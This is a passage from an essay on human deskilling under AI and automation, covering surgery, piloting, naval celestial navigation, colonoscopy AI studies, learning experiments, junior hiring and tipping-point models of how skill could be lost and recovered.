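Trainees' self-ratings suggest that open surgical skills are not all fading equally. *The endovascular performance spectrum of vascular surgery departments in Germany* cites an American survey in which 78.1 per cent of vascular trainees considered themselves very competent in general endovascular techniques, but only 46.9 per cent in open surgery on the abdominal aorta. The same share as for endovascular techniques, 78.1 per cent, felt very competent at clearing the carotid artery in the neck, which is also an open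 operation. Self-ratings are weak evidence of skill, though they may influence which operations new surgeons offer.

Between 2018 and 2024, American trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology performed about as many hysterectomies (removals of the womb) as before, but more of them by keyhole surgery. They performed fewer operative deliveries. *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* found this decline even among the trainees with the most experience, so a few heavily practised trainees were not making up for the others. The causes may include rising trainee numbers and changes in where patients are sent, as well as new techniques.

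One hospital avoided the decline in open aortic surgery. *Operation time and clinical outcomes for open infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports that it adopted the endovascular method early but still used open surgery for about half its repairs over two decades. Its operating times and results remained stable. The surgeons kept doing open repairs because they thought open surgery was better for some patients, and this also kept them in practice. An employer would find it harder to justify having staff work without AI if the only benefit was practice.

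None of these records shows surgical skill collapsing once cases fall below a particular number. They mostly count operations, and that count can fall for years before anyone tests whether surgeons can still perform the procedures.

### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 working airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. All 16 had learned to fly by hand, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the main aids switched off.

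The pilots' hand-flying skills held up well. During arrivals, pilots flying by hand without a flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) left their course in only 1 of 48 cases. They made somewhat more speed and altitude errors than the autopilot, but the differences in this phase could have been due to chance.

The pilots had more trouble working out where they were, what to do next and which instrument to trust. Only one completed the navigation test without a significant error.

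| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify where to abandon a failed landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Avoid nearing a stall with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 |

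The researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of faults for the last two tasks. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not check the other instruments or deal with the problem in time.

Mengelkoch and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1971. Pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of a flight. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how fast the skills had faded. They also found that pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors. Following the automation closely may preserve skill, but the more distracted pilots might have been less attentive to begin with.

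The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its first alert on manual flying, *Manual Flight Operations*, in January 2013. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), it listed six manual exercises that it had added to compulsory airline training, including recovery from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings. It encouraged pilots to fly some whole arrivals and departures by hand, but advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, without scientific evidence for the number. Pilots have no agreed figure for how much manual practice is enough, unlike surgeons, who have recommended minimums, though these may be somewhat arbitrary.

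The FAA's later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), warns that pilots know many standard test exercises so well that passing them may not show their true skill. It recommends adding unexpected problems. The study supports this advice, since pilots who said they practised instrument faults in regular training handled the surprise faults no better than the others. The guidance is not legally binding, though the exercises it lists as required are.

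Pilots get little hand-flying practice on ordinary flights. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average. At five minutes a flight, 400 short flights a year would provide about 33 hours of hand-flying and 50 long ones about four, shared among the pilots on each flight. Pilots may soon get even less practice. Daleo's *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (2026) reports that the FAA has proposed criteria for an Embraer system billed as the first automated take-off system for commercial passenger jets.

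### Refreshing people or replacing their teachers

A rusty pilot can practise in a simulator with an instructor who still has the skill. The same kind of practice could help an obstetrician who learned breech delivery years ago, or an endoscopist whose skill has faded while they used AI. It will not be enough for someone who never learned the skill and has nobody to teach them.

Counting the doctors who can perform a procedure doesn't show whether the others are out of practice or never learned it. Suppose two hospitals have each lost a skill, so that none of their ten doctors can currently perform a certain procedure safely. In the first hospital, all ten once performed it regularly and need a week of supervised practice. One visiting teacher could restore the skill there in ten weeks, even if the teacher took one doctor at a time. In the second, none of the doctors has ever performed the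 procedure, so the hospital would need a full training programme and enough patients for it.

When individuals' skills fade, a profession can eventually lose its teachers, even if daily work changes no further. Casner and colleagues caution that their reassuring result for hand-flying assumes thorough early training and could stop holding if pilots learned differently. Pilots who relied on automation from the start might have no old habits to revive, and some of them would eventually become instructors. Regulators would have to test instructors and recent graduates separately to detect this early.

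Simulators can preserve a skill only if somebody knows what to simulate and can judge the result. Surgeons can practise sewing artificial blood vessels, but an experienced teacher still has to show them which mistakes would matter in a patient.

### The US Navy returns to the stars

Before satellite navigation, naval officers found their position by measuring the angles of stars and the sun with a sextant. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), the US Navy ended all fleet training in this skill in 2006, brought it back for ship navigators in 2011 and planned to restore it for enlisted sailors too. Officials worried about cyberattacks, and an instructor at the US Naval Academy said the computer systems had "no backup".

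Sources disagree about when the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. The Los Angeles Times gives 1998, while the Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), gives 2006. Some teaching continued elsewhere in the Navy after 1998 (TheBlaze, *There Was a Stir When the Naval Academy Stopped Teaching This Old-School*, 2015). The Academy resumed lessons in 2015, on the orders of the head of the Navy. Soon afterwards, an instructor asked a class of 20 who had ever found their position by the stars. One hand went up halfheartedly and another wavered (Michigan Public, 2016).

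The Navy could start teaching celestial navigation again because the knowledge had survived elsewhere. Officers who studied it in 1998 would have been only in their late thirties in 2015. The Naval Academy's offshore sailing team still navigated by the stars in a race to Bermuda once its boats were 50 miles from land. Textbooks also cover much more of this skill than of surgery, since the main steps are taking measurements, using tables and doing arithmetic.

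Celestial navigation was also easy to practice, because students could check a sextant position against the satellite one and learn from the error without putting anyone at risk, as a medical trainee might a patient. The Navy could make the subject compulsory without persuading insurers or competing employers.

The Academy teaches celestial navigation again, but it's less clear how much competence this has restored. Its course includes only three hours on the subject, and Ocean Navigator objects that it leaves out the core of a celestial navigator's work. Nearly 600 midshipmen a year get some practical exposure on summer cruises, but a fair test would be to switch off the satellite receiver and ask graduates to find the ship's position.

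An obstetric service could not copy this approach, even with the same authority and budget. The Navy can show hundreds of students the same stars on one clear night, but a hospital trying to restore breech delivery has to wait until a woman with a breech baby wants a vaginal birth and someone who can teach the skill is on duty.

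## Measurements since AI tools arrived

Researchers have measured how AI tools affect people's unaided skill, the hiring of beginners and the knowledge people share publicly. Some studies found losses, some found no change and a few found gains. None recorded the collapse of a profession, but they covered periods from less than an hour to a few years, so they could easily have missed the start of one.

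### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software.

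Before the AI software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

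The study measured how doctors worked without AI on some days while they were getting used to having it on others. Communications of the ACM incorrectly describes this as what happens when doctors suddenly lose access to AI.

The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. Deskilling partly offset by AI could explain this result, but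 so could a change in patients or workload that affected examinations both with and without AI.

The fall was also much larger among the five women than among the 14 men. The women's detection rate went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the men's went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women therefore account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. They may have relied on AI more, or they may have had unusually high detection rates in the three months before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues raise the second possibility for the two centres with the highest starting rates.

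Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at almost the same rate, 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. This suggests the growths they missed were mostly less serious, although advanced adenomas were too rare in the study to be sure.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, suggest that the doctors' skills may have shifted. With AI watching for growths, a doctor might pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skill that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with AI switched off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. The Polish study did not measure the other tasks, so it can't show whether patients gained anything in exchange. In their reply to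 this and other letters, the Polish researchers call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say that better studies must determine whether the effect is genuine.

### Results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing recovery. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 millimetres across, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

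| Doctors | When they worked without AI again | Detection before AI | Detection later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | On days between AI use | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | After AI had been removed | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | After AI had been removed | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was large enough to rule out chance. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. This is plausible because someone with decades of practice is unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. A lapse of attention is a better explanation than forgetting, and an earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI.

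The Norwegian trial didn't test anyone without AI during the middle phase, so nobody knows whether the doctors had lost any skill to recover. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, which may mean that they largely ignored the AI. The results are also compatible with a fall in their unaided detection from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

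A longer study in Japan was also reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

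All the Japanese doctors worked both with and without AI, so the study had no group that never used it. Doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, adds that the research took place at a single centre and that the team included developers of the software. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers accept that the patients examined with and without AI may have differed in unmeasured ways.

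Doctors in both the Polish and Japanese studies did about half their examinations without AI, so the amount of unaided practice doesn't obviously explain why the results differ.

If the Polish loss is real, it affects how researchers should judge the software. Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials usually compare AI with unaided examinations by doctors who also use AI. In Poland, such a comparison would show detection rising by 2.9 percentage points with AI, from 22.4% to 25.3%. But detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than before AI arrived. Hospitals therefore need to measure unaided skill before they introduce AI, because later measurements may already include the loss.

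### Students and programmers

Experiments with learners concern the inflow to the stock of competence described earlier, because learners may fail to acquire a skill that experienced doctors already have.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested mathematics students at a large high school in Turkey for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. Some students practised with their textbooks and notes, some with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and some with a version of it that gave hints instead of solutions.

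Compared with textbooks and notes, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users then scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and its users showed no detectable deficit in the exam. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of such experiments, says this result suggests but does not establish that better design can reduce the harm. The result at least weakens the idea that any use of AI during practice must damage learning.

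The 17 per cent is a gap between groups of students who were still learning. It doesn't measure how fast people forget a skill they already have, although Park and colleagues use it as a rate of forgetting in their model.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied programmers learning to use Trio, a code library for programs that handle several tasks at once. According to the AI company Anthropic, which published an account of the experiment, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. Half had an AI assistant, and all took a quiz afterward.

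The AI users scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI user would have about a 30 per cent chance of beating someone who had worked without AI. The AI users finished in a median of about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Engineer's Codex, a software blog, reports that the gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs to repair faulty AI code.

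Participants who asked the AI for explanations, or asked it conceptual questions while writing the code themselves, tended to learn more. But they chose how to use it, and keener learners may be more likely to ask for explanations. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions some readers' assumption that the paper proves AI makes people slower and less intelligent. The paper supports a narrower claim about what people learned from one short task. Those who scored badly might catch up after a few weeks of using Trio, or might never need to understand it.

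Later experiments, which Fan summarises, point in both directions:

| Study | Participants | Effect of AI access on later unaided performance |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 1,222 adults | Lower by about 0.42 standard deviations |
| Barcaui (2025) | 120 students | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes (2026) | 211 students | Higher by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain left after a week |

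How people used AI seems to explain much of the difference. In Liu's trials, the harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes's study, people who used AI to explain concepts gained most, and those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had AI. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues with 968 participants, people improved by almost a full standard deviation when AI assessed their own attempts at empathic communication.

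The longest delay among these tests, Barcaui's 45 days, is short compared with a career. The Turkish and Trio experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are much less capable than current assistants. Newer systems can do more of a task without help, so their users may have fewer reasons to think it through, but these systems may also be better teachers.

Evidence from a large learning platform suggests that unsupervised test scores could hide such losses. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions and found that, after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. The students' scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised ones.

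Fan argues that companies' records of AI use have a similar gap. They cover millions of conversations, mostly about skilled work, but don't show whether a user could do the work alone. Experiments test this, but with at most about a thousand people. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skill formation across a whole population.

### Fewer beginners in exposed jobs

A profession can also lose competence because people never enter it. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that checking and directing AI requires judgement that people have traditionally gained in junior jobs, and that AI may now be eroding those jobs. Their argument is conceptual, and they describe the early employment data as somewhat unclear.

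Fan cites studies by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) as evidence that firms adopting AI hire fewer junior workers. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

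Lambert and Schindler offer remote work as a rival explanation. Its effect is hard to separate from that of AI because people do most jobs exposed to AI on a computer, often from home, where beginners are harder to supervise. Comparing exposed jobs that people must do on site with those they can do remotely would help separate the two. A missing trainee is a loss of competence whatever the cause, so the explanation matters mainly for the remedy. Restricting AI would do little if employers were avoiding beginners because nobody was in the office to teach them.

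Wu (September 2026) finds no spike in graduate unemployment. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 19 per cent gap, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in sales counts as employed, even though software firms have one fewer trainee. To learn whether a profession is replacing the people who leave, researchers would need to count those who complete its training and stay.

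Even a lasting fall of 19 per cent in recruitment need not cause a collapse. In the invented profession of 100 practitioners, it would reduce the yearly intake from 4 to 3.24, and the headcount would fall gradually towards 81, reaching about 94 after ten years. The training school would close only after a lasting cut of more than 40 per cent. The employment figures can't show whether a real profession has such a threshold, because they don't include how many experienced staff are available to teach or how many are needed.

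### Do fewer posts mean less knowledge?

The best-known evidence on shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting there fell after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. This fits the first step in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, in which people who get private advice from AI contribute less to shared knowledge.

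But the number of posts is a poor measure of new knowledge, because many questions repeat earlier ones. Suppose programmers post 1,000 questions a week, of which 900 already have answers on the site and 100 are new. If they ask AI 800 of the repeated questions instead, posting falls by 80 per cent and the public loses almost nothing. If they also ask AI 50 of the new questions, posting falls by 85 per cent, only slightly more, but the site gains half as much new knowledge as before.

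Researchers would therefore learn more by counting questions with no earlier answer and recording how long each takes to get a correct one. They would also need to check whether the discussions had moved elsewhere, as Kallel and El Louadi warn. A company's private chat may preserve its own staff's competence without helping programmers at other firms.

The number of people who regularly solve new problems on the site would measure competence better than the number of posts, though still only roughly.

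### Why the results fit both patterns

The Polish study has data from only two points in time, which fit either gradual erosion or sudden collapse. If the fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent continued at the same pace, the rate would reach zero in little more than a year, which nobody expects. The Japanese study followed doctors for longer but found no decline, so its results don't distinguish the two patterns either.

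Few of the studies vary how much people use AI. To see whether skill falls smoothly or suddenly as use increases, researchers would need to compare people who use AI for a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of their work. In the main colonoscopy comparisons, doctors used AI for about half their examinations, or for every examination in one phase.

Recovery is even less well tested. The Norwegian trial removed AI after some months and had not measured a loss of competence. Its doctors had to return to unaided work, so the trial couldn't test whether people would choose to give up AI, which is the obstacle to recovery in the models of Lambiotte and of Frigerio and colleagues.

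Another problem is that the experiments test individuals, whereas a renewal threshold usually depends on whether a group can train newcomers. None counts the people who can still teach. A department where 15 of 20 doctors pass an unaided test might have ten capable teachers or only one, with the same average score.

### A test that could tell them apart

Researchers could start with departments that don't yet use AI and test how well all their doctors work without it. They could then randomly assign each department to use AI for none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of its routine cases. Every six months, they would test the doctors without AI on a random sample of cases and count how many could still do the work and how many could teach it.

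A smooth decline across the five levels would suggest gradual erosion, but a sharp drop between two levels would not by itself prove a tipping point. Researchers would next move some departments up from a quarter to half and others down from three-quarters to half. Under gradual erosion, the two groups should end up with the same unaided skill. If their skill settled at different levels, despite similar staff, patients and training, that would be strong evidence of hysteresis. The researchers would have to wait until skill had stopped changing, since a slow recovery can look like no recovery, as it did for years with northern cod.

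Researchers could also withdraw AI completely from departments that had lost different amounts of skill and give each the same retraining. The table shows invented results for departments of 20 doctors. In the last column, training fails if fewer than five skilled doctors remain.

| Skilled doctors when AI is withdrawn | Skilled three years later, gradual erosion | Skilled three years later, renewal threshold of five |
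|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 17 | 16 |
| 6 | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 |

The two patterns are almost identical in the first two rows, so a study that withdrew AI while most doctors were still skilled would find a good recovery under either pattern. The threshold is visible only in the badly depleted departments.

No hospital should let its staff lose that much skill for an experiment while patients depend on them. Researchers could use simulated cases or a less dangerous task. They could also study hospitals that lose their AI software to a long outage or an expired contract, if someone had already tested the staff without AI. These natural experiments would be less reliable, because a hospital that lets its contract expire may differ from others in ways that also affect skill.

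The test would have to be large. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 30 to 35 per cent. At that rate, five levels of AI use and four test dates would require almost 14,000 colonoscopies. The real number would be higher because doctors in the same department tend to perform similarly. Testing for a threshold in training would also require many departments, however many patients each treated.

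Fan proposes a study of students that could supply part of this evidence sooner. With students' consent, it would link records of how they use AI to later tests taken without it, including tests on unfamiliar problems. A separate experiment would vary whether AI supplies answers, hints or feedback. Fan expects the effects in ordinary use to be smaller than in the experiments so far, so the study would probably need thousands of students. It would show how learning changes with the amount and kind of AI use. To test for a tipping point as well, it would have to follow students after they stopped using AI and compare those who had lost a little skill with those who had lost a lot.

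## How long correction stays possible

Nobody yet knows whether competence lost to AI erodes gradually or collapses past a threshold, so employers and governments may have to act before researchers find out. How long they can safely wait depends partly on the answer, but even a gradual decline can eventually become impossible to correct.

### A deadline without tipping

Suppose a profession has 10,000 practitioners, spread evenly across a 40-year career. Each year 250 retire and 250 newcomers replace them. Then recruitment stops. Each newcomer trains for five years under one supervisor, who can take only one trainee at a time.

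The headcount now falls by a steady 250 a year. The table shows what happens if recruitment restarts at different dates, assuming that everyone with five years left before retirement takes a trainee and that newcomers can supervise others as soon as they qualify.

| Year recruitment restarts | Practitioners left | Able to see a trainee through | Back to 10,000 within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,500 | 6,250 | 5 years |
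| 20 | 5,000 | 3,750 | 10 years |
| 30 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 20 years |
| 34 | 1,500 | 250 | 35 years |
| 35 | 1,250 | 0 | Never |

In year 35 the profession still has 1,250 practitioners, but all of them will have retired by year 40, before a new trainee could finish. Passing trainees from one supervisor to another therefore wouldn't help.

This depletion is linear, and the problem is the practitioners' age. If the same 1,250 people were spread evenly over a 40-year career, nearly 1,100 of them could supervise a trainee to the end of training. A regulator who counts practitioners without checking when they will retire would miss the deadline for correction.

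A little recruitment removes the deadline for correction. If 25 newcomers a year keep qualifying, the headcount levels off at 1,000, and those people could rebuild the profession within 20 years. Even one newcomer a year would leave 40 practitioners, who could rebuild it within 45 years, provided that the skill is no harder to pass on in a small group. The 19 per cent employment gap among young workers in AI-exposed jobs is far from a complete halt in recruitment. The deadline is probably a greater danger for a small speciality, whose few employers might all stop recruiting at once.

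Records and AI tutors could replace part of the supervision. If they cut the supervised period from five years to two, the deadline would move from year 35 to year 38. If they instead let each supervisor take ten trainees at a time, a restart in year 34 would rebuild the profession within 10 years instead of 35, but a restart in year 35 would still fail. Only a tutor that could teach the whole skill would remove the deadline, and practitioners would have to test it while some were still working. Retired practitioners who came back to teach would also delay the deadline, but only for as long as they were willing to teach.

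Disuse could bring the deadline much closer. Suppose AI takes over the work in the year recruitment stops, and practitioners can no longer teach after ten years without practice. Training would then have to restart by year 5, when the profession still has 8,750 members.

### Acting after a threshold

If there is a true tipping point, the time left for correction depends on how quickly people can reverse the cause. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) studies this with a model of a fishery in which a large fish eats a smaller species, which eats the large fish's young. Either species can dominate. Angling can tip the balance towards the smaller species by removing the large fish, and shoreline development can do so by removing the fallen trees where the large fish's young hide.

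Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that managers could still prevent a permanent change by cutting the catch as late as ten years into an ecosystem shift caused by angling. If shoreline development caused the shift, they had to start restoring the habitat at least 45 years before it began.

Skilled work has fast and slow remedies too. A hospital can switch off its AI software in a day, and the US Navy could order celestial navigation back into its courses. Supervisors, like the fallen trees, are slow to replace, because a specialist may need ten years to train and several more to become a good teacher. Late action may be enough if a profession lacks only practice, but if it lacks teachers, the remedy has to start well before anyone sees the decline speed up.

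A system that changes slowly also gives people time to correct the cause after it has passed a threshold. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in A Changing Climate*, describe such a system as living on "borrowed time". Their thresholds are levels of global warming above which, for example, an ice cap can't persist in its present state. The equivalent for skill is the amount of AI use above which the high state can't persist. The renewal threshold is instead a level of the stock of skill itself.

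One of their models covers the Atlantic current system that carries warm water north, with a threshold of 4°C of warming. In one scenario, warming exceeds the threshold by 1°C and takes about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, and the current collapses. In another, warming exceeds it by 2°C but settles in 1,150 years, and the current weakens sharply, then recovers. Similarly, in the fishery with a quota of 11, cutting the quota in year 24 still saved the stock.

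For a smooth rise and fall in the cause, the system is safe if:

χ < 16τ²/t²

Here t is the time spent above the threshold, and τ is the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance once the cause is back at a safe level. χ is the size of the overshoot divided by the gap between the threshold and that safe level. If τ is five years, the system can spend up to 20 years above the threshold and still recover when the overshoot is as large as the gap, but only 10 years when it is four times as large.

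*Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, 2017) derives this rule and also considers random disturbances, which give each overshoot a probability of tipping rather than making it simply safe or unsafe. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the rule overestimates the safe time for large overshoots. Doubling a small overshoot cuts the safe time by about 29 per cent, but doubling a large one can cut it by up to half.

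In Battu's model of skill, the rule is too cautious. In the earlier example with an AI intensity of 0.75, a fully skilled group recovers from a small setback in about six months once AI is gone. The rule therefore allows less than four years to remove AI, while the model's actual limit is about thirteen and a half years. Neither figure is a forecast, because nobody has measured a recovery time for a real profession.

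Ritchie and colleagues find that a system that has crossed a threshold must spend some time back below it to recover fully. They also say that the point of no return depends on how fast people can reduce whatever pushed the system past the threshold. With AI, reducing it fast enough may be the harder condition to meet. In Lambiotte's model, reliance on AI can outlast the advantage that created it, unless people relearn quickly.

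Interactions between professions add another risk. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) models a slow system that pushes a faster one towards its threshold. As the link between the two gets stronger, the fast system goes from never crossing its threshold, to crossing it without tipping, to tipping. In some cases, the push depends on how fast the slow system is changing. For example, a hospital that loses anaesthetists might have to cancel so many operations that its surgical trainees no longer get enough practice. Surgical training might survive a slow loss, because the hospital could rearrange the work, but fail after a rapid one.

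These results come from simple models with thresholds that the researchers chose in advance. Steven Lade, quoted in Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), worried that people could misread the climate study as permission to do nothing for a century. Waiting would be a mistake with skills too, because an overshoot is safe only if it is reversed quickly. But the results weaken any argument that crossing a threshold is enough to make a loss permanent.

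### Would anyone see it coming?

Ecologists have looked for signals that a tipping point is near, the best known of which is critical slowing down. *Time scale of resilience loss* explains that an ecosystem close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its measurements vary more and each becomes more like the one before. This signal is appealing because ecologists can look for it without knowing where the threshold is.

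The same slowing happens in Battu's equation. The table shows how long a small loss of capacity takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size, again assuming that capacity would halve in a year if nobody explored.

| AI intensity | Recovery time, high state disappears at 0.583 | Recovery time, no threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 5 months |
| 0.25 | 9 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 26 months | 10 months |
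| 0.55 | 47 months | 11 months |

The difference is large only when AI use is already near the critical level. Even without a threshold, recovery takes about twice as long in the last row as in the first, so slower recovery alone doesn't show that a collapse is coming. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always give warning signals like this but never tip. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, show that even fairly simple ecological models can also collapse without the usual signals.

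A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more collapses. In the population experiments of *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a loose test gave warnings up to 16 days ahead but raised false alarms more than half the time. A strict test gave about 10 per cent false alarms and caught at most 65 per cent of real collapses. Suppose a regulator applied a test this good to 1,000 hospital departments, of which 100 were close to tipping. It would correctly flag 65, miss 35 and wrongly flag 90 healthy ones, so most of its alarms would be false.

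The strongest field evidence comes from Peter Lake, where researchers gradually added predatory fish over three years to destabilise the food web. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* reports that warning signals appeared more than a year before the shift was complete. The researchers also monitored a neighbouring lake that they left alone. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, they sampled the lakes daily and took sensor readings every five minutes. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that the method needs this kind of intense, continuous monitoring.

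Ordinary records have been less useful for early warning, as *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* found for lakes. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that managers have to decide without knowing which populations will crash, whereas experimenters know afterwards which ones did.

There is far less data on skills than on lakes. The PISA results provide seven averages over 19 years, and the Polish colonoscopy study compares only two periods. Hospitals could record detection rates every week, but if a group of doctors did 50 unaided examinations a week and had a true detection rate of 28 per cent, its recorded rate would often move by six points through chance alone. That would easily hide a small change in how the group's skill varied.

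*Turning back from the brink* (2010), the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the fishery study by Biggs and colleagues, says that warning indicators rise strongly only once the shift has started. They are useful if managers can respond at once and reverse the cause quickly, but they usually come too late for slower remedies. The researchers suggest defining a critical level at which managers must act, instead of waiting for the indicator to change.

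A profession could set such a level for something it can count directly. In the retirement example, a regulator might require recruitment to restart when fewer than 2,000 practitioners have five years left to teach, which would happen just after year 27, about eight years before the deadline. The regulator would need a register of ages and teaching duties, and occasional unaided tests to check that the listed supervisors still have the skill. This count is much easier to collect than five-minute readings and measures the part of the profession that takes longest to replace, but it won't locate a hidden tipping point.

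### Does gradual change permit correction?

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will take decades to transform society gives reason for hope. Thirty-four years is plenty of time to restart recruitment, and a slow-moving system can survive a temporary overshoot. But whether a decline is slow enough to correct depends on how long the remedy takes. A loss spread over 20 years leaves little time to spare if people need five years to notice it, five to agree on a response and ten to train specialists.

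A slow decline can also delay the decision to act, because a manager may never reach a point where they have to explain why nothing has been done. Gradual change permits correction when somebody measures how well people work without AI and how many teachers remain, and has the authority to respond. Otherwise, the extra time may only let people get used to the decline.

How long correction stays possible also depends on the state of skills and institutions before AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's institutions serve people tolerably well. One objection is that skills and institutions were already weakening before AI, which would leave less room for further loss.

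There is some evidence that human competence was already declining before generative AI was widely used. Average PISA mathematics scores were falling before the pandemic. In the international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, mostly before people had much access to generative AI. Professionals were also getting less practice in some skills, such as open vascular surgery and submarine design.

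The invented profession of 100 practitioners lost its training school 40 years after its intake was halved. If earlier cuts had already reduced it to 80 practitioners, the loss would have taken 27 years, and from 70 it would have taken 17. Without the school's threshold, the headcount would fall towards 50 from any of these starting points. An earlier decline therefore does much more harm if there is a threshold ahead.

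The literacy figures are weak evidence that professions are near a threshold, because most surgeons and engineers come from the top levels of literacy, which stayed fairly stable in the American survey.

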